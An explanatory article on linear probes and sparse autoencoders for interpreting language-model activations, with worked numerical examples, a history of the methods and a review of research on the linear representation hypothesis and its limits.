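# Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and the assumption that concepts are directions in a model's activations

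## What are linear probes and sparse autoencoders?

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two tools for finding out what a neural network represents. Both work on the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one concept they have chosen in advance, such as whether a text mentions a country. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It breaks each activation into a sum of a few parts from a long learned list, and researchers then try to work out what each part stands for. Most current work applies both tools to large language models, partly to study the models and partly to watch or change their behaviour while they run.

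### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

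Four numbers are enough for an example. Suppose the embedding of the token "Paris" is (1, 0, 0.5, −0.5), the first layer adds (0.5, 1, 0, 0), and the second adds (0.5, 0, −0.5, 1.5). After two layers the residual stream at that token holds

x = (2, 1, 0, 1).

This is an activation, which is a vector, or equivalently a point in four-dimensional space. Real activations have hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and the model computes one for every token at every layer.

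A single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and the matrices that read from it and write to it in the same way, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The neurons inside a layer are more plausible as natural units, but they can also be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector, and its dot product with an activation (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add) measures how far the activation extends along it.

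### The linear probe

A linear probe gives each coordinate of the activation a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates, and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a vector of weights, as long as the activation, and b is a single number that sets the threshold. A positive score means "yes". Suppose a researcher has trained a probe for the concept "this text is about France" and obtained w = (1, −0.5, 0.3, 0.5) and b = −1. For the activation above,

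score = (1)(2) + (−0.5)(1) + (0.3)(0) + (0.5)(1) − 1 = 1.

The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability, here about 0.73. Geometrically, the probe divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to w. Only the activation's component along w affects the score.

The weights come from labelled data. The researcher collects texts, marks each one 1 if it is about France and 0 if it is not, runs them all through the model and saves the activations. Training then searches for the w and b with the lowest average logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. For one example with label y and predicted probability p, it is

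loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

If the Paris text is about France, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If it is not, the loss is about 1.31. Each training step adds a small multiple of (y − p)x to w. With y = 1 and a step size of 0.1, w gains roughly (0.05, 0.03, 0, 0.03), which turns it slightly towards an activation whose score was too low. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that training the probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training changes the probe's weights but not those of the model under study.

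A probe scores each token's activation, so a text with many tokens gets many scores. The simplest way to get one score for the whole text is to average them over all tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its linear baseline this way.

Researchers then test the probe on examples they did not use to train it. A common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three texts about France score 2.1, 1.0 and 0.3, and two other texts score 0.5 and −1.2. The text about France has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing probes because it does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who deploys a probe still has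 to choose one and accept the false alarms that result.

### The sparse autoencoder

Where a probe has one vector of weights, a sparse autoencoder has thousands or millions. Its units are latents (many papers call them "features"), and each has an encoder vector, which decides when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. In matrix form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

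Each entry of z is a score much like a probe's, except that ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The output x̂ is a reconstruction of the activation. It is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a constant.

An SAE normally has far more latents than the activation has coordinates. This is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can store more concepts than its activations have dimensions because few concepts are active at once. The toy dictionary below has six latents for the four-number activation x = (2, 1, 0, 1). Its b_dec is zero, and each latent uses the same vector for encoding and decoding, as in the SAEs from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

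| Latent | Direction d | d·x | Encoder bias | Value z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 2.2 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| B | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0 |
| E | (0, 0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| F | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Two latents fire, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = 1.5 (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) + 1.2 (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) = (1.92, 0.9, 0, 0.96).

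It misses x by a squared distance of 0.018. A better fit exists: values of 1.67 on A, 1.25 on B and 0.08 on F would rebuild x exactly. The training loss explains why the SAE may still settle for two latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents, with λ as its price. At λ = 0.1 the two-latent version costs 0.018 + 0.27 = 0.288, while the exact version costs 0 + 0.30. The penalty has bought a shorter description at the price of a small error. (The decoder directions need a fixed length, or some equivalent correction. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by making every z tiny and every direction long.)

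However, the penalty pulls all values towards zero, including those of latents that should be strongly active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced it with a Top-K rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and trained on the reconstruction error alone. With k = 2, the encoder in the example would keep A and B. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys later variants, including JumpReLU, which learns a threshold that latents must exceed to be active, and BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than the number for each input.

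Real dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 latents per coordinate, a ratio they call standard. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, have 2,304 coordinates, so the SAE has 73,728 latents. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. At that size, up to 90 per cent of latents can go dead, meaning they stop firing altogether, in runs without countermeasures. Better starting weights for the encoder and an extra loss that gets dead latents firing again cut the share to 7 per cent in the largest SAE.

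### How a latent gets its label

Training a sparse autoencoder produces directions but does not label them. To label a latent, researchers look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. When there are millions of latents, they use a language model to do this. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted from earlier work on neurons, a language model reads samples of text that activate the latent and writes a short description of the latent. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent activates on other text. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

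The scores are often modest. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, GPT-4 described one as responding to the letter "W" and words that begin with it, and that description scored 0.55. Its label for another, "legal terms and court case references", scored 0.19, and its label for a third, about actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides a much cleaner example. The team trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. One latent fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand of this latent's activations fitted that label. All the strong activations fitted, but some weaker ones were on references to other bridges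 and tourist attractions, so the label describes the strong activations better than the weak ones.

Top examples can also mislead. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits both examples but is too broad. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that even arbitrary directions in activation space often yield plausible-looking explanations. A label is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on texts that should activate the latent and on similar texts that should not.

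### What each tool is for

A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that a researcher is already looking for and can define well enough to label a dataset. An SAE produces its own list of candidate concepts, which may include some that nobody thought to test for but may lack the one a researcher wants. Gao and colleagues combined the two methods to check whether their SAEs had learned familiar concepts. For each of 61 yes/no tasks, they trained a probe on each latent separately and kept the best latent.

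Finding concepts is the oldest use, but monitoring is now probably the most practical one, at least for probes. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own computation, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch attempts at cyber misuse. A probe can score each token as the model generates it, so it can raise an alarm before the answer is finished. However, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists obstacles to wide adoption, including the need to build probes into the software that runs the model.

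Steering means changing an activation to change the output. To raise latent A in the example from 1.5 to 5, we add 3.5 times its direction to x, which gives (4.8, 3.1, 0, 1), and then run the remaining layers on the altered vector. Anthropic demonstrated this publicly with *Golden Gate Claude*. When Anthropic turned up the bridge latent, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

An edit of this kind also provides evidence about whether the model uses the concept and whether these activations affect the output at all. A probe alone can't provide this, because a high AUC only shows that the activations correlate with the labels. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise treating a probe's finding as a hypothesis to test with intervention experiments.

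### Where the tools came from

Language researchers were training classifiers on hidden activations by 2015. Alain and Bengio named the linear version and gave it its standard form in 2016. They worked with image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of a probe trained to identify the object in the picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. A layer can lose information about the input but cannot add any, so Alain and Bengio explained the fall by how the information is arranged. On their account, a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, rather than how much is there, and training pushes the network to make that information easy to use by the end.

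Sparse autoencoders descend from work in neuroscience. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* described small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. The method minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number and size of the weights used. Although nothing in the method specified edges, the patterns it learned were small oriented edges and stripes, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. This result encouraged the idea that sparseness can uncover the real parts of a signal.

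Two papers from autumn 2023 made the approach popular for language models. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of small open models and found that the latents were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, splitting the layer's activity into 4,096 latents. They had tried more powerful algorithms but chose the simple autoencoder partly because a stronger method might recover concepts from the activations that the model itself cannot extract.

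### A concept as a direction

Both tools grew out of the intuition that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. Templeton and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. Word vectors and the transformer's architecture both lend it some support. With word vectors from the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In a transformer, layers take their input from the residual stream through weighted sums and add vectors back to it, so a direction is a convenient format for passing a concept from one layer to another.

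Sparse autoencoders rely more heavily than linear probes on the idea that concepts are directions. A linear probe needs only some direction that separates "yes" cases from "no" cases, while a sparse autoencoder needs the whole activation to be a sum of a few such directions, one for each concept present. Sharkey and colleagues count the successes of both tools as evidence that some concepts are directions. Researchers have found counterexamples in some models to the stronger claim that all concepts are directions.

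## What does it mean to say that a concept is represented linearly?

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the hypothesis's name by December 2025, up from 16 at the end of 2023. These papers make different kinds of claims. Some are about how a model encodes a concept in its activations, some about how a probe can read the concept out, and some about what happens when a researcher adds a vector to an activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, so an experiment can support one of them without settling the others.

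### Writing, reading and changing a concept

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate writing from reading. Linear representation is the claim about writing:

f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … = Σ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

Here f(x) is the activation for input x, zᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i in that input, and aᵢ is the fixed direction along which the model writes the concept. Linear accessibility is the claim about reading. It holds if each concept also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation approximately returns the strength:

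⟨bᵢ, f(x)⟩ ≈ zᵢ(x)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives the probe's output as Σ zⱼ(x) ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over all concepts j. The probe is exact if ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is 1 and bᵢ is perpendicular to the direction of every other concept. Any nonzero terms from other concepts are called interference.

The vector that measures a concept can differ from the direction along which the model represents it. Suppose a model represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). If we probe for cat with the cat direction itself, we get 2.6, which is too high because the happy component adds 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the happy direction and returns exactly 2.

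Some interference is unavoidable when there are more concepts than dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that reading concepts with weighted sums takes more dimensions than storing them does. A linear probe can also read a concept from activations that don't fit the formula for writing. For example, if a model stores one concept's strength in the first coordinate and fills the others in some complicated way, the probe can still read that concept perfectly.

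The third claim is that adding a multiple of some vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output without changing other concepts. Whether this is true depends on the later layers, so we can't determine it from a formula for f(x). But the example shows which vector to try. Adding the cat direction (1, 0) raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged, while adding the cat probe (1, −0.75) raises the cat reading by about 1.56 and lowers the happy reading by about 0.94.

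Researchers often overlook this difference because both vectors are lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues point out that the two vectors transform differently when the coordinates change. If we double the second coordinate of every activation, the second entry of each writing direction also doubles, but the second entry of each probe vector must halve to give the same score. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by the angle between them therefore requires choosing a geometry, and papers seldom defend their choice.

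### Three versions and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how several of these claims fit together at the point where a language model chooses its next word. The model has a final activation λ(x) for the text so far and an output vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of each word is

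P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For "male⇒female", the pairs include king and queen, and man and woman. The paper uses this definition to state three versions of the hypothesis.

The subspace version holds if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all the other differences are positive multiples of a single vector γ_W.

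The measurement version says that a linear probe can read the concept. It follows from the subspace version in one step. The probability formula gives

ln [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ_W,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So γ_W is itself a probe for whether the next word will be female. It is cleaner than a trained probe, which could pick up accidental correlations. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe trained on them might partly detect French.

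In the intervention version, adding a vector λ_W to the activation changes this concept and no other. By the same formula, adding cλ_W changes the log-odds of queen over king by cα λ_W·γ_W. So λ_W must have a positive dot product with γ_W and a zero dot product with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English⇒French. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable.

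Here too the vector that reads and the vector that changes are different, and training does not fix the angle between any two concepts. We could multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A, multiply every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, and get exactly the same probabilities with different angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose a geometry on purpose. Their causal inner product is one in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, which leads to a family of suitable products, and they use the simplest:

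⟨γ, γ′⟩_C = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Multiplying by its inverse turns γ_W, the vector used to read a concept, into λ_W, the vector used to change it: λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W.

They tested this on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical. For 26 of the 27, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. They left each pair out when estimating the direction it was tested against. The exception was "thing⇒part", which showed no common direction. The French⇒Spanish vector separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male⇒female vector did not. When they added increasing amounts of the male⇒female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and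 "king" fell out of the top five.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than the alignment within concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can also make vectors perpendicular.

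The definition also covers few concepts because it needs pairs of single-token opposites. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has none. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

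### All concepts or some?

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks use directions to represent all their concepts, from a weak version, in which they use directions to represent some of them.

The strong version is easy to test, and it has failed. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because it claims only that some concepts are directions. A single good example is enough to make it true, and there are many. But researchers can't use it to predict whether another concept, or a concept in another model, will be a direction.

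Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. Small changes to any of them can reverse the result. One of their examples is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The same name can also refer to different concepts. In Park and colleagues' tests, "gender" means the change from "king" to "queen", but in other work it means a stereotyped guess about a nurse's gender.

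Their proposed definition has two parts. A concept is linearly represented at a layer if some weighted sum of the activation, plus a constant, predicts the concept on the dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the corresponding way. This definition would let researchers settle most disputes. However, the first part defines what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility, which does not require the activation to be a sum of concept directions. A result that meets this part justifies using a linear probe, but on its own it doesn't justify using a sparse autoencoder. Many papers cite the hypothesis to justify both.

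### Four ways to arrange a concept

Whether a concept counts as "linear" also depends on the shape its values form in activation space. The table shows four cases, each with two coordinates.

| Arrangement | Sketch | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Sentiment of strength s lies at (s, 0) | One weighted sum gives s |
| Flat subspace | A place e km east and n km north of a city lies at (e, n), and any point of the plane can occur | Two weighted sums give e and n |
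| Curve in a flat subspace | Hour h of a 12-hour clock lies at (cos 30h°, sin 30h°), a ring of twelve points with nothing inside | Two weighted sums locate the point, but finding the hour takes a nonlinear step |
| Nonlinear rule only | "Mentions exactly one of France and Spain" is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1), false at (0, 0) and (1, 1) | No straight line separates true from false |

Authors agree about the first and last rows but disagree about the middle two. Yao and colleagues count a flat subspace as linear because an invertible linear change of coordinates turns it into another flat subspace of the same dimension. They consider even the circles for days and months compatible with linearity, since each circle lies in a plane. Lee and colleagues list circles and spirals as counterexamples.

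This dispute is partly about words. We can write the clock as cos(30h°) a₁ + sin(30h°) a₂, which has the form of the sum above. But the two strengths are not separate concepts, since each limits what the other can be and neither means anything alone. A linear probe can detect "three o'clock" perfectly, because a straight line can separate any single hour from the other eleven. But it can't return the hour as a number from 1 to 12, because every weighted sum rises and falls again as we go round the ring.

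### What each tool needs

A linear probe for a yes/no concept needs a flat boundary that separates the "yes" activations from the "no" activations well enough for the purpose, on the layer and data where the probe will be used. The rest of the activation can have any structure that preserves this separation, so the other concepts may be few or many, and they may lie on curves.

A sparse autoencoder has to explain the whole activation, so it needs much more:

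- Additivity. The activation must be close to a sum of fixed directions. If the presence of one concept bends the direction of another, a fixed dictionary can only approximate the result.
- Sparsity. Only a few concepts may be active at once. Otherwise the penalty or the Top-K rule removes some that are really there.
- Non-negative strengths. ReLU does not allow a latent to be negative. A scale such as sentiment, which runs both ways along one direction, needs two latents, one for each end.
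- A code that one layer can find. The encoder has to recover the strengths in a single step.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) states the hypothesis as a postulate with the first three properties, and adds that different sparse combinations of concepts must produce clearly different activations. This guarantees that some method can recover the concepts' strengths, but that method may be slow or nonlinear, and an SAE's encoder may be unable to recover them. Garg and colleagues showed that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does little to increase the number of concepts it can handle. An SAE's encoder is a probe of this kind for each latent, so it needs concepts to be linearly accessible as well as linearly represented.

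If the postulate holds and the data contain enough combinations of concepts, the data nearly determine the dictionary. Peng and colleagues proved that no other exact dictionary can describe inputs with fewer active concepts, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. In their example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk invents the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until a tree appears alone, when the speaker also needs a word for "no sidewalk" and would have done better with "tree" and "sidewalk".

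The theory also predicts that SAEs of different sizes should share many latents, because each should first find the most common concepts in the data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70 per cent of the latents in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one. Across SAEs trained on different kinds of text, between 26 and 59 per cent of latents matched, compared with at most 15 per cent of directions found by principal component analysis, an older method. SAEs have a reputation for instability, but these results are better than it would suggest, and they are some evidence that the postulate is approximately right for those models. However, the remaining 30 per cent of latents had no such match, and the models each produce one vector per text, unlike the residual stream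 of a chatbot.

### Why expect linearity at all?

Word analogies are the oldest argument for linear representation, but they are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of analogies like the one about "king" and "queen" on early tests, but fewer than 30 per cent on BATS, a larger and more varied set. Park and colleagues took 22 of their concepts from BATS and found common directions for nearly all of them. The two studies used different models, but their results would be compatible even if they hadn't. The differences between paired words can point in broadly the same direction, far more so than for random pairs, and still be too noisy to identify the exact word.

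Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to derive linear representations from how models are trained. In their model of language, each word corresponds to a combination of yes/no concepts, and the text so far determines some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty, but not whether it is male or female.

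Some texts leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned the correct odds of male to female for these texts, and that the odds don't depend on the other concepts. Then each text's vector has the same dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) as with γ(woman) − γ(man). The two differences can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these vectors, so their projections onto the space the vectors span are parallel.

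When a text does determine gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. Softmax, the exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities, never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of the two words apart. With this kind of loss, gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates the cases by the widest margin. Because the texts are the same for every word pair, it converges to the same direction for all of them.

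In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, differences between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with the matching word directions, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. Their proofs use a much simplified model in which the vectors are free entries in a lookup table instead of being computed by a network, and the result about gradient descent covers only one part of the training problem.

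Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from the model's architecture instead. Attention heads use a matrix to copy information between tokens, and the model's last step multiplies the activation by another matrix. They prove that any concept that passes through such a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in every context. However, the theorem covers only "communicable" concepts, which by definition must already be decodable by a weighted sum, so it does little to predict which concepts will be linear. A transformer's MLP layers can compute nonlinear functions of the activation, and Saurez and colleagues exempt concepts that act through nonlinear gating, such as the step that computes attention weights.

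Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear last step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some runs with other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in circles and the probe succeeded. A linear last step seems to lead the model to represent the answer linearly, which it may or may not do otherwise.

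This pressure is strongest at the end of the network, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Several of the known nonlinear arrangements, including spirals for numbers, appear in the last layer. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch, which is a problem for the theories. Lee and colleagues point out that the results of both Park and Jiang concern the final activation, just before the model picks a word, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers.

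Whether a relation is represented linearly may depend partly on the training data. Lee and colleagues cite work on two language models in which relations between things often mentioned together, such as countries and capitals, were linear, while relations between things less often mentioned together, such as companies and their chief executives, were not. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a theorem that links linearity to a model's output probabilities. Under certain conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for all outputs, such linear properties hold in both or in neither.

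Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, do cover hidden layers, at the price of a much simpler network, and they treat linearity as a matter of degree. Their networks see shapes in two colours. The researchers measure the direction from circle to square once among red shapes and once among blue ones, and take the cosine similarity α between the two. Perfect linearity means α = 1. In a network without nonlinearities, training ends at

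α = (1 − r) / (1 + r), with r = √(ν_in ν_out).

ν_in measures how strongly the inputs encode the combination of shape and colour compared with shape alone, and ν_out measures the same for the training targets. The alignment becomes perfect if either is zero, but stops at 0.6 if both are 0.25. Activation functions such as ReLU weaken the alignment further, and Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in the open models DINOv3 and Gemma 4.

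The degree of alignment, α, determines how well a probe works outside the setting where it was trained. If a probe is trained on red shapes and tested on blue ones, its error rate is approximately Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how far apart the blue circles and squares are relative to their spread. With k = 2, the probe misclassifies about 2 per cent of the blue shapes if α is 1, and about 12 per cent if α is 0.6.

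## Can a concept be stored linearly and still be out of a linear probe's reach?

Yes, a model can write every concept along its own fixed direction, as linear representation requires, and we may still be unable to tell from any weighted sum of the coordinates whether a given concept is present. This can happen even in two dimensions.

### Five concepts in a plane

Take five unit directions in a plane, 72° apart:

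a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.309, 0.951), a₃ = (−0.809, 0.588), a₄ = (−0.809, −0.588), a₅ = (0.309, −0.951)

Suppose each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and at most two are present at once. That allows 16 combinations: none, five single concepts and ten pairs. The activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present.

| Concepts present | Example | Activation | Distance from origin |
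|---|---|---|---|
| None | { } | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Two that are 144° apart | {2, 5} | (0.618, 0) | 0.618 |
| One | {1} | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Two neighbours | {1, 2} | (1.309, 0.951) | 1.618 |

Each of the last three rows represents five combinations, which lie in five different directions from the origin. So all 16 activations are distinct, and a lookup table with 16 entries identifies all five concepts without error.

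A linear probe for concept 1 can't do the same. Its score must be above the threshold at (0.191, 0.588), where concepts 1 and 3 are present, and at (0.191, −0.588), where concepts 1 and 4 are. Because the score is a weighted sum, it must then be above the threshold everywhere between those points, including at their midpoint, (0.191, 0). But concept 1 is absent at (0, 0), where no concept is present, and at (0.618, 0), where concepts 2 and 5 are. The score must be at or below the threshold at both of those points, and therefore also at (0.191, 0), which lies between them. No weights can satisfy both conditions. The best linear probe classifies 14 of the 16 combinations correctly.

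Small networks do learn such arrangements. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists pentagons among the patterns that appear in toy models trained to store more concepts than they have dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for a concept that some decoder can recover to the required accuracy but no linear decoder can.

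The example depends on more than one concept being present at a time and on each concept having a fixed strength. If only one concept could be present at a time, a probe would work, because the activation's dot product with a₁ is 1 for concept 1 and at most 0.309 for any other. If strengths could vary, even the lookup table would fail, because the activation (0.618, 0) could come from concepts 2 and 5 at full strength or from concept 1 alone at strength 0.618.

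### Interference

The cause is interference from the other active concepts, each of which adds its strength times its overlap with the probe, ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, to the score. If we use a₁ itself as the probe for concept 1, the overlap is 0.309 with concepts 2 and 5 and −0.809 with concepts 3 and 4. The combination {1, 3} then scores 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, while {2, 5} scores higher, at 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618, even though it doesn't contain concept 1.

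A probe perpendicular to the other direction worked for "cat" and "happy", but it is not enough here, because a vector perpendicular to a₂ still overlaps with a₃, a₄ and a₅. Changing the probe moves the interference from some concepts to others.

A concept's probe must have little overlap with the other concepts' writing directions, but the writing directions can be close to one another. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, one per concept, then add one large vector to every writing direction and a different one, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. All the writing directions become almost parallel, but their overlaps with the probes hardly change, so every probe still works. Finding that writing directions are close together is therefore not enough to show that linear probes will fail.

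### How many dimensions reading takes

Garg and colleagues also worked out how many dimensions d a model needs to store m concepts if at most k are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and every reading must be accurate to within ε.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Among the sets of concept strengths that would produce the observed activation, the decoder finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. There are at least (m/k)^k ways to choose which k of the m concepts are active, and the logarithm of that number, k log(m/k), is roughly how much information the activation has to carry.

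If a linear probe must be able to read each of m concepts, with at most k active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The number of concepts can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The extra dimensions are needed because many concepts can be active at once, so none are needed when k is 1, as in the pentagon.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each concept gets a vector whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flips, and the same vector is used as its probe. The chance that two such vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so once d exceeds about (4 ln m)/μ², some choice of vectors keeps every overlap below μ. At most k concepts are active, so the total interference on any probe is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps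 the interference within the tolerance ε and gives d ≈ 4k² ln m/ε². The k is squared because the overlaps must shrink in proportion to 1/k, while random overlaps shrink only in proportion to 1/√d.

The lower bound has to rule out every other arrangement, including those with separate probes and writing directions. The overlaps ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an m × m matrix, whose diagonal entries are close to 1 if the probes work. This matrix is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so its rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some pair of concepts must interfere by more than ε/k.

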